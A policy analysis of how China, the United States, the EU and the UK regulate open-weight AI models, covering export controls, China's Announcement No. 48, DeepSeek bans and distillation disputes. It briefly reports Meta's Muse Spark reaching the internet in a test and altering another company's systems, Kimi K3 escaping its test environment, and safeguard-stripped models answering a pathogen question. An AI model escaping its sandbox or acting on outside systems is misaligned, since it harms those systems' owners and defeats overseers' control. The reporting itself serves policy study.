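China's main AI rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to services based on both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These duties fall on whoever runs the service, whether that is the model's developer or a company that downloaded the weights. Someone abroad who uses the same weights does not have to file.

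Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI-generated content to carry a visible or audible notice and a hidden mark, usually in the file's metadata. The operator of an online service can add both automatically, but someone who runs the model on a private server can leave them out.

More recent rules apply more directly to model development. According to the University of Turku, guidelines from April 2026 require organisations that work on AI to set up ethics committees, and government departments organise expert reviews of high-risk work, such as systems that can influence public opinion or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger risk assessment. Neither the guidelines nor the law was written specifically for open models.

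The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, treats open release as a source of risk because flaws in a published model spread to whatever people build on it, and because criminals can adapt the model more easily. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards could cover the decision to publish weights, but they could also follow the experts' drafts that would give open models lighter treatment.

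Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster of Stanford University infers that officials did not consider the release of K3 or its predecessors an unacceptable risk. Open models have won China users and goodwill abroad, and the strongest ones need such expensive hardware that dissidents are unlikely to use them undetected. Webster thinks a major cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen might change officials' minds, but they could respond by requiring better safeguards without banning release.

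Chinese experts also told Webster that because American companies are ahead, they would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. He puts the American lead at roughly six months. Estimates for autumn 2026 are mostly closer to four, and a government needs some of that time to notice a problem and agree on a response. This plan also works only if the Americans tell Beijing what went wrong.

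The United Kingdom had no framework aimed at open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues reviewed its policies in 2025. UK AISI tests models with their developers' cooperation, as it did with K3.

### The dispute over reviewing open models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the United States is wrong to exclude these models from its review. He thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he blames the exclusion on an industry campaign, led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, that succeeded too well. He thinks developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level before making a separate business decision about whether to publish its weights.

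MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. When he wrote in August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason to exempt the newer model from tests the older one would face just because more people will be able to run it. He also cites researchers who found that K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

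The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Criminals would then use a version the government had not approved. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't mention whether the answer would have worked.

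MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness. Customers can sometimes fine-tune them in ways that weaken their safeguards, and competitors can distil them by training another model on their outputs. He concludes that developers should not leave out a safeguard just because someone could remove it.

This understates the difference between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's fine-tuning data, close the account and repair the model, and distillation takes time and money and usually produces a weaker copy. But the objection also assumes that reviewers would test the model only with its safeguards on. They could first remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, which is the more informative test for an open model. Safeguards also still protect the many people who run a model as published and have no wish to attack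 anyone, since an accident like Muse Spark's does not require a malicious user.

It is harder to decide what to do about models that fail, which MacCarthy wants to ban. He argues that, contrary to the common view, a ban could work even after the weights are public, because users still need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the files or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and American law reaches both. He compares this to bans on guns and illegal images, which work despite some evasion. His argument is plausible for large models, since few people own enough hardware to run K3 at home, but less convincing for small models and for files on ModelScope or BitTorrent. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are the weak point and looks to cooperation with China to deal with them.

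AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* takes the opposite side, arguing that policymakers rely too heavily on safeguards inside models and that the resulting proposals would hold back open developers more than closed ones. Some bills in Congress would allow open release only for low-risk frontier models, and the article warns that they would make it a crime to upload or even download others. This is a reasonable objection to a licensing system, but a weaker one to testing that simply gives the results to the developer and government, which is all the federal framework formally provides for closed models.

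### Duties that a developer cannot meet after release

Most of the laws and codes above assume that a developer keeps some control over its model. The table shows how much of that control remains after the developer releases the weights.

| Duty | While the developer holds the only copy | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assess dangerous abilities | Possible | Possible, and outsiders can check the results |
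| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless |
| Monitor use | Possible through server logs | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Report incidents | Possible | Possible only if the developer hears of them |
| Correct a flaw | Change the model for everyone | Publish a new version while old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Delete the official download |
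| Recall the model | Switch it off | Impossible |

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recall as getting it back from users or disabling it. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3, the company could delete its own pages and ask other sites to do the same, but it could not obey a recall order.

Incidents involving open models are hard to report because the developer may never learn of them. The developer of a closed model may find evidence of criminal use in its own logs, but when criminals run an open model on a rented server, the victim sees only the attack and may never learn which model was involved. The EU Code suggests that developers also look for incidents in police reports, news, social media and research, and make it easy for users and downstream companies to contact them. These methods will find some cases but will tend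 to miss careful attackers, so a low number of reports could mean either that a model is safe or that nobody recognised its role in attacks.

A developer can limit its loss of control over a model by offering it through an API before releasing the weights. During that period, it can watch how people try to misuse the model, let governments test it, and fix the problems found. None of the rules described here sets a minimum length for this period.

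## When publishing weights counts as an export

A government that wanted to delay an open release, for example until its own experts had tested the model, would need legal power over publication. Export law is an obvious source of that power, because people abroad can download whatever a developer publishes. American export controls do not cover published weights. In October 2026 China proposed treating an open release as an export that requires a licence, though the authorities would grant the licence automatically. The EU follows an international rule that is mostly similar to the American one.

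### Exports that never pass through customs

Governments first wrote export controls for goods such as weapons and machine tools, which customs officers can stop at a port. Most governments now also control software and technical knowledge, which can leave a country without any object crossing the border. An engineer who emails the design of a missile part to a customer abroad has exported it, and so has one who puts the design on a server and gives the customer the password. Under American law, a company in Texas that shows controlled technology to an employee on a work visa has made a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.

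Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on whether its product fits a description on a control list, which defines items by technical characteristics such as speed or precision. If it does, the exporter applies for a licence and names the recipient, the destination and the intended use. Officials then decide whether they trust that recipient.

Export licensing suits a company that sends model weights to one foreign laboratory. A developer who uploads weights to Hugging Face has no particular recipient to name, and in most Western countries the upload needs no licence because export rules exclude published technology. A company might therefore need a licence to send weights to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to publish them online, where the same laboratory could download them.

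The exclusion mainly protects science. A state cannot keep foreigners from learning what is already in libraries, and few governments want physicists to apply for a licence before they publish a paper. This reasoning works well for information that is already public, but it is weaker for a first release, because the developer's own act of publishing the file removes it from export control.

The United States does make exceptions. Its regulations still control computer files that tell a machine how to make a gun, even after someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could try a similar exception for weights, but developers would probably challenge it in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption case, a federal appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech covers source code. It is an open question whether that right also covers weights, which people cannot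 read the way they read code.

### The American Diffusion rule

The United States came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule was about advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a digest of the rule by the Chinese think tank 赛迪智库, describes the entry as covering certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses. Cheung and Wang describe the entry as a worldwide licensing requirement that did not apply to published weights.

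An American developer would have needed a licence to give a business partner in Brazil a copy of a closed model above the threshold. If the developer had posted the same weights on Hugging Face, the partner could have downloaded them without anyone needing a licence.

The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published one, since a foreign buyer could get something better for free. Each strong open release, wherever it came from, would have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered. By the same logic, the EU's Code of Practice does not require developers to guard the weights of models weaker than those already available for download.

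The Commerce Department explained that, for now, the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also noted that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Most estimates now put that gap at only a few months, so this second argument would be weaker today.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected that the rule would hold back American innovation and offend dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither objection had much to do with weights, but the withdrawal also removed entry 4E091, and Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

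Cheung and Wang quote two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who wrote in June 2026 that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, so Chinese models can spread around the world and the American system can hardly block them. The exemption for published weights matters even for models made in China because Hugging Face is an American company. Without it, a download from an American server to a user in Kenya might count as an American export.

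### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

The two models to which the Commerce Department restricted access were both closed. On 12 June 2026, it imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), a note from the risk-analysis company RANE. A worldwide shutdown of both models followed but has since ended.

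The June controls imply a wider idea of an export than the Diffusion rule did, because they make sense only if access to a model, or what users can learn from it, can itself be an export. The rule's Entry 4E091 covered model weights, which foreigners who use Claude never receive. The Commerce Department had earlier advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software online does not by itself export the software.

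A rule against foreigners using a model is hard to apply to an online service. A company can see roughly where a customer is connecting from, but it cannot easily check the customer's nationality, and a French engineer on a work visa in California may count as a foreigner. The only way to be certain that no foreigner uses the model is to switch it off for everyone.

The department could not have done the same to an open model. RANE says Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws in software. That may overstate GLM-5.2's ability, since the larger Kimi K3 fell far short of the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests. But anyone with enough hardware could download GLM-5.2, and no export order could have taken those copies back.

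If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights a week before the order, the weights would have been outside the regulations and on servers in many countries. The government could stop the model because Anthropic had kept control of it. This gives a developer that fears such an order a reason to publish its weights early.

### How China arrived at its draft

In China, legal scholars had proposed controls on open weights before the government did. Cheung and Wang describe a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May 2026, where Chen Bing of Nankai University set out a scheme with three levels:

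- developers would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with regulators;
- strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls;
- core technology that bears on national security would normally stay unpublished, or reach only a tightly controlled circle.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a negative list that would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone find system vulnerabilities or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Read literally, the part about vulnerabilities would cover nearly every strong coding model, including several that Chinese companies have already released.

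Chinese officials were consulting companies by early July. RANE, citing Reuters, reports that the officials discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. They also considered restricting funding for AI start-ups and making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies involved and reports that the talks covered models they had not yet released.

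Later that month the Financial Times reported further consultations, which also covered training data and chip technology, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the Ministry of Commerce had talked to companies about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service.

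A strict version of that limit would have ended open release in its current form, because both foreign and Chinese users can download weights from a public page. Moonshot nevertheless posted K3's weights on 27 July, and the ministry eventually published a much milder proposal.

### Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. CSET explains that companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part under any circumstances. The restricted part is much longer, and other laws set out how officials review those exports.

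A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions in the draft's annex, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the announcement, lists as follows:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies as one of the ten most capable models.

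The compute threshold is the same as the Diffusion rule's, but the other conditions make the Chinese test broader. A parameter count is a crude measure of capability. K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so a smaller model that used more of its parameters at once could be as capable and stay below the parameter threshold. The top-ten condition would cover such a model, but it depends on who does the ranking, since a model can be fifth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another. Rank is also relative, so there will always be ten models in the top ten, however safe or dangerous they are.

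The draft's controls can apply to a model of any size because of its training data. Chinese law distinguishes "core data", which bears on matters such as national security, from less sensitive "important data". 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data. The draft would also restrict AI agents above a set level of performance, and prohibit their export if they mainly serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

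The draft does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The existing weights of K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore need no licence. 荣 points out that this exclusion does not apply to ERNIE 5.0 because the model is closed.

The exclusion covers only what is already public. For new releases, 商务部 (2026) said in answers published the same day that open-sourcing AI technology counts as an export that would receive an automatic licence, so a company could export almost as soon as it filed. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction between models already released and future ones. A Chinese developer would therefore have to file in order to publish weights, whereas in the United States publication takes the weights outside the export system.

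For other ways of selling a model abroad, the ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves China. If a Chinese company installed an unpublished restricted model on the servers of a bank in Jakarta, it would need a licence. If it put the model on its own cloud servers in Indonesia, it could get an automatic licence, because it would keep control of the weights. The rules would not apply if it let the bank use the model through an API, a website or an app, or if it supplied a lightweight version that runs on the customer's own devices.

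The Chinese government's proposal would require a filing to publish weights but leave services alone. This is almost the reverse of what happened to Anthropic in June, when the US government stopped foreigners from using closed models as a service but had no control over published weights.

The draft is also more lenient than Chen's scheme. He wanted a security assessment before the open release of frontier technology, but the ministry mentions none in its answers. The prohibited list does include something like his top level, since a company could not publish a model trained on core data.

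The ministry says the revision is not aimed at any country, and 玉渊谭天 contrasts China's objective technical thresholds with the American practice of sorting countries by how much Washington trusts them. But the ministry also promises extra help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China launched in July with 28 other states. This also favors some countries over others, although non-members face only the ordinary rules.

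### Registration before the catalogue takes effect

The licences will not exist until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue. In the meantime, exporters must register listed technology before they export it, a requirement that took effect on 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

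Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they give the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These details fit a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient and usually no price. But a developer that publishes weights under a licence open to everyone does license Chinese technology for use abroad, and officials seem to interpret the duty as covering such releases.

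玉渊谭天 stated that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration within a week of the announcement and had gone on to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates this as the companies having "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that officials had approved the releases. The Chinese text describes only a completed formality. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the account comes entirely from 玉渊谭天, which is close to the state and wanted to reassure the industry.

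Public comments closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final catalogue. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, a developer must register but does not need one of the new licences.

### Why Beijing favours open release and still wants a say in it

Open weights help China make up for a shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. China's biggest technology companies together invested less than $40 billion in AI in 2025, while the four largest American ones invested at least $350 billion. A company that publishes its weights gets improvements from developers around the world without paying for them. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model directly, which weakens the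 advantage Nvidia gets from its software.

There are diplomatic reasons as well. Zhang Huibin argues that countries adopting Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". Companies have a simpler motive. A product director at Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API" if you are Chinese, so the company had to publish its weights to reach them. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its strongest models to sell through its API.

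Beijing seems most afraid of losing a whole company. 荣 traces the new rules to Manus, an AI agent whose makers developed it in China before moving their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The registration triggers closely fit this case because they include sales of intellectual property and changes of control.

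Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) argue more broadly that China, which used to depend on imported technology, now also exports its own and has to keep core technologies from leaking out. 荣 adds that a control list gives China something to bargain with in international talks on AI.

The ministry puts more emphasis on misuse. Its main example is AI that writes and mutates malicious code on its own, which it says could harm both China and the rest of the world if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it. The worry is sensible, but a licence that officials grant automatically does nothing to address it. Beijing seems to be holding its power over open releases in reserve. Once every developer has to file before publishing, Beijing can quickly stop one kind of release by changing the licence terms, without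 writing a new law.

### The EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technologies to control. Its members include the United States, Russia and almost every EU country, but not China. The lists are not binding, and each member writes them into its own law. The lists exempt most technology and software "in the public domain", meaning technology and software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright alone does not count as a restriction.

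The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation adopts the Wassenaar lists and their public-domain note. It defines export to include sending software or technology outside the EU electronically, or making it available electronically to people there. Uploading a file from Paris could therefore be an export if the file were on the EU list and not yet public. Neither the Wassenaar lists nor the EU's has had an entry for AI model weights as such, so Mistral can publish a new model without an export licence.

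Some models might fit existing entries. Since 2013, Wassenaar members have controlled software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. A model trained only to break into networks might qualify, but a general-purpose model that is good at hacking probably would not, because it was not specially designed for that.

EU countries can also require a licence for unlisted items that an exporter knows are meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This rule works best when the buyer is identifiable. A developer who publishes weights knows only that someone may misuse them, not that a particular buyer will.

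The public-domain note also leaves some doubt about how licence terms affect a model's status. A developer that forbids users to pass a model on plainly restricts its dissemination, so the weights may not be in the public domain even though anyone can download them. A ban on military use limits what people do with the model but arguably not whom they give it to. A licence that withholds rights from a whole region, as some of Meta's have done, is harder to classify.

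A Dutch case suggests that the EU rule protects first publication less than the American one does. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing research in an American journal on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. He obtained it under protest. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The virus was on the EU's control list and weights are not, so the case does not apply directly to weights today. But it suggests that if the EU ever listed weights, a member state could argue that a model enters the public domain only after its release, so the release itself needs a licence.

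The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to add a common entry for model weights to its control lists soon. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia can veto one, and China would not be bound by it. The table compares the current position for a frontier model, with China's column based on the October draft.

| What the developer does | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends unpublished weights to one foreign company | No entry for weights, but sanctions and end-use rules may apply | Licence | No entry for weights, but sanctions and end-use rules may apply |
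| Publishes new weights | Outside export control | Automatic licence | No licence, because weights are not listed |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside export control | Outside export control | No licence |
| Sells access through an API | Normally allowed, but blocked for two models in June 2026 | Outside export control | Normally allowed |

### Would a successor to Kimi K3 need a licence?

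If the revised catalogue takes effect in its October form and Moonshot then finishes a model with 3 trillion parameters, that model will be restricted technology whatever its capabilities, because it exceeds the parameter threshold. The exclusion for public technology covers K3's weights but not the new model's, even if Moonshot started from K3 in training it. Under the rules in force when Kimi K3.1 Pro went online in early November, Moonshot needed at most to register.

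Moonshot could still offer the model to foreigners through its API on the first day without filing anything. Before it posted the weights, it would have to apply for an automatic licence. Posting them only on ModelScope, the Chinese platform, would probably not avoid this requirement if people abroad could download the weights and the model's own licence allowed them to use it.

The release could be ineligible for an automatic licence because of its training data or the terms of the Kimi K3 License. If the model was trained on core data, its release would be prohibited and no licence would be available. The ministry offers automatic licences for "open-sourcing", but China has no legal definition of the term, and the Kimi K3 License gives some users less freedom than others. If officials decided that such a release was not open-source, Moonshot might need an ordinary licence. Under China's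 general rules for restricted technology, the initial review alone can take up to 30 working days.

Hacking ability is the most serious difficulty. The draft lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the prohibited technologies and AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities among the restricted ones. K3 attempted to write exploits when British and American testers asked it to, and its successor will presumably be better at it. The draft deals with large models separately, so officials probably had specialised tools in mind. But if they applied the malicious-code entry to a general-purpose model, Moonshot could not lawfully publish that model.

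If none of this applied, an automatic licence would change little for Moonshot's users, who would get the same files at about the same time. It would change more for the government, because officials would know in advance that a powerful model was about to become public, and a developer that published without filing would break the law. Officials might not learn how dangerous the model was, because the current registration form covers recipients and prices, and the ministry has not announced any safety test for the licence. Other governments would get advance notice only if Beijing told them. If Beijing refused a licence, American export law would still allow a company in California to publish an equally capable model the same day.

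## Restrictions on using foreign open models

A government can restrict what people in its own country do with a foreign model's weights, even though it cannot stop the developer from publishing them abroad. Many governments began imposing such restrictions in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app suddenly became popular worldwide. Most of their rules apply to the app or to government computers and have little effect on a private company that runs a downloaded copy of the model.

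### Four kinds of restriction

The simplest measure is to block an app or online service. A regulator can order the developer to stop serving local users, or ask Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Regulators usually object that users' prompts are sent to servers in China. Neither the ban nor this objection applies to people who run the same model offline, because their prompts aren't sent to China.

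Governments also bar foreign models from their own devices and purchases. In February 2025, Virginia's governor barred state employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment, and barred anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks, according to *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. If "DeepSeek's AI" includes the weights as well as the app, an official may not run them on an office laptop, even offline, but may run them on a home computer.

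Sanctions and trade listings target a model's developer. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it but does not stop Americans from using those companies' products. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

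Treasury sanctions are stricter because they generally forbid Americans to deal with a sanctioned company or its property. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American customers could no longer pay for its API. Large hosting companies would also struggle to offer Kimi K3 on their own servers. As Just Security explains, K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first.

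Sanctions on a developer might not make it illegal to run a free copy of its model. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that disguises cryptocurrency transfers, it said that Americans could still copy the open-source code and post it online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody owned or controlled any longer. Moonshot, however, claims rights over K3 through its licence, so a court might treat the model's weights differently.

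Only a ban on the weights would clearly cover a copy that a private user runs offline. Senator Josh Hawley proposed one in January 2025, in a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, but Congress has not passed it. Just Security suggests a narrower rule that would bar American companies from hosting Chinese models, under the Commerce Department's existing powers over foreign information technology. Officials could enforce such a rule against large companies, whose auditors and employees might report violations, but they have no practical way to find a copy of the weights on a private computer.

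| Measure | What it stops | Effect on a downloaded copy run offline |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an app or online service | Use of the developer's app, website or API | None |
| Ban on government devices or purchases | Use by officials and often by contractors | Depends on the wording, but none for private users |
| Sanctions or trade listing of the developer | Payments, contracts or exports to the developer | Probably none if the user never deals with the developer |
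| Ban on the weights | Downloading, hosting or running the model | Makes it illegal, but officials can rarely detect it |

### Measures against DeepSeek outside the United States

Italy acted first, on privacy grounds. Its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

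South Korea's privacy regulator also objected to DeepSeek's app, and the company paused new downloads there in February 2025. Existing users could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after the company changed its privacy policy. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content, because it transferred data to China unlawfully.

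Taiwan and Australia cited security instead, and restricted only government use. Taiwan's premier announced a ban for government agencies on 3 February 2025, citing the risk that information would leak to China. Australia's Home Affairs Department told agencies the next day to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from official systems and devices. Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers the same week.

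The Czech Republic distinguished most clearly between DeepSeek's service and its model weights. In July 2025 the country's cybersecurity agency issued a warning about DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, and the government banned the company's products from the state administration. The warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if their code is open to inspection and they run locally without contacting the company's servers.

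South Korea's pause on downloads lasted about ten weeks. The Italian, Australian, Taiwanese and Czech measures had no end date when adopted, so they presumably still apply. None of them forbids private companies from running DeepSeek's weights on their own machines.

### The American dispute of 2026

The American dispute has covered private companies as well as government offices. In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. A week later the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. Such use was legal. The heads of Coinbase and the start-up Lindy were among the executives who publicly recommended it to save money, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot.

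*CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the government wanted such restrictions by early July. On 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", as quoted in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the panic was backwards. Nvidia sells the chips on which most companies run open models, so it would lose business if the government restricted them.

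On 24 July Huang shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter posted by Microsoft whose signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The letter concedes that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but argues against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It does not mention China, although it appeared days after reports that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

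The letter began with 25 companies and grew to more than 200, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. OpenAI and Google joined a day after it appeared. Some signatories, including DoorDash and SpaceX, had a direct interest in Chinese models. DoorDash used many of them, and SpaceX was buying Cursor.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, it issued a separate statement that also opposed a ban on open weights, but called for chip export controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

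On the day the letter appeared, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. This was the main new step against a Chinese model, but DHS did not disclose it for almost three months. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reported the order in October. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from the news blog Bot Mutiny. An agency therefore cannot avoid the ban by buying a chatbot that an American company built on downloaded DeepSeek weights.

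Most of DHS's reasons concern the online service. It worries that DeepSeek collects personal data, sends prompts to servers in China and has serious flaws in its iPhone app. If an agency ran the model offline, only one of the risks that Bot Mutiny lists would remain: the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Agencies can ask for an exception if removal would harm essential work.

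The order may be hard to carry out. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that third-party uses are difficult to track. It is also unclear how much DeepSeek a product must contain for the order to cover it. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on outputs from its own R1 model, and American companies have since adapted that version further.

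By December, federal restrictions on use still applied mainly to the government's own systems. A December 2025 law restricts DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which the DHS order does not cover. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from foreign adversaries on federal systems, but Congress had not passed it by 19 October, when its sponsor promoted it in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The government does not appear to have imposed Bessent's sanctions or a general ban on corporate use.

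### Distillation as a reason for restriction

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about developers who distil competitors' models in violation of their terms of service, often through false accounts.

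The American government has made increasingly specific allegations. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

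The industry letter asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* takes this as a rejection of the charge that Kimi is based on stolen material. That overstates the letter, which doesn't discuss any particular model.

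Even if the distillation allegations are true, they are a weak reason to restrict use on security grounds. A hospital cannot judge whether a model is safe to run from how its developer obtained the training data, since a distilled model could be harmless and one that a Chinese company trained without distillation could contain a backdoor. Distillation is a better reason for sanctions, which might deter the next campaign by reducing the developer's revenue. But people who run free copies of a model bring its developer no revenue that the United States could cut off.

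### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published their findings on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The 50-page report is the most detailed official account of how American companies use Chinese open models. Over seven months, the committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies and academics. Some of those developers compete with Chinese companies, and the report's classified annex is not public.

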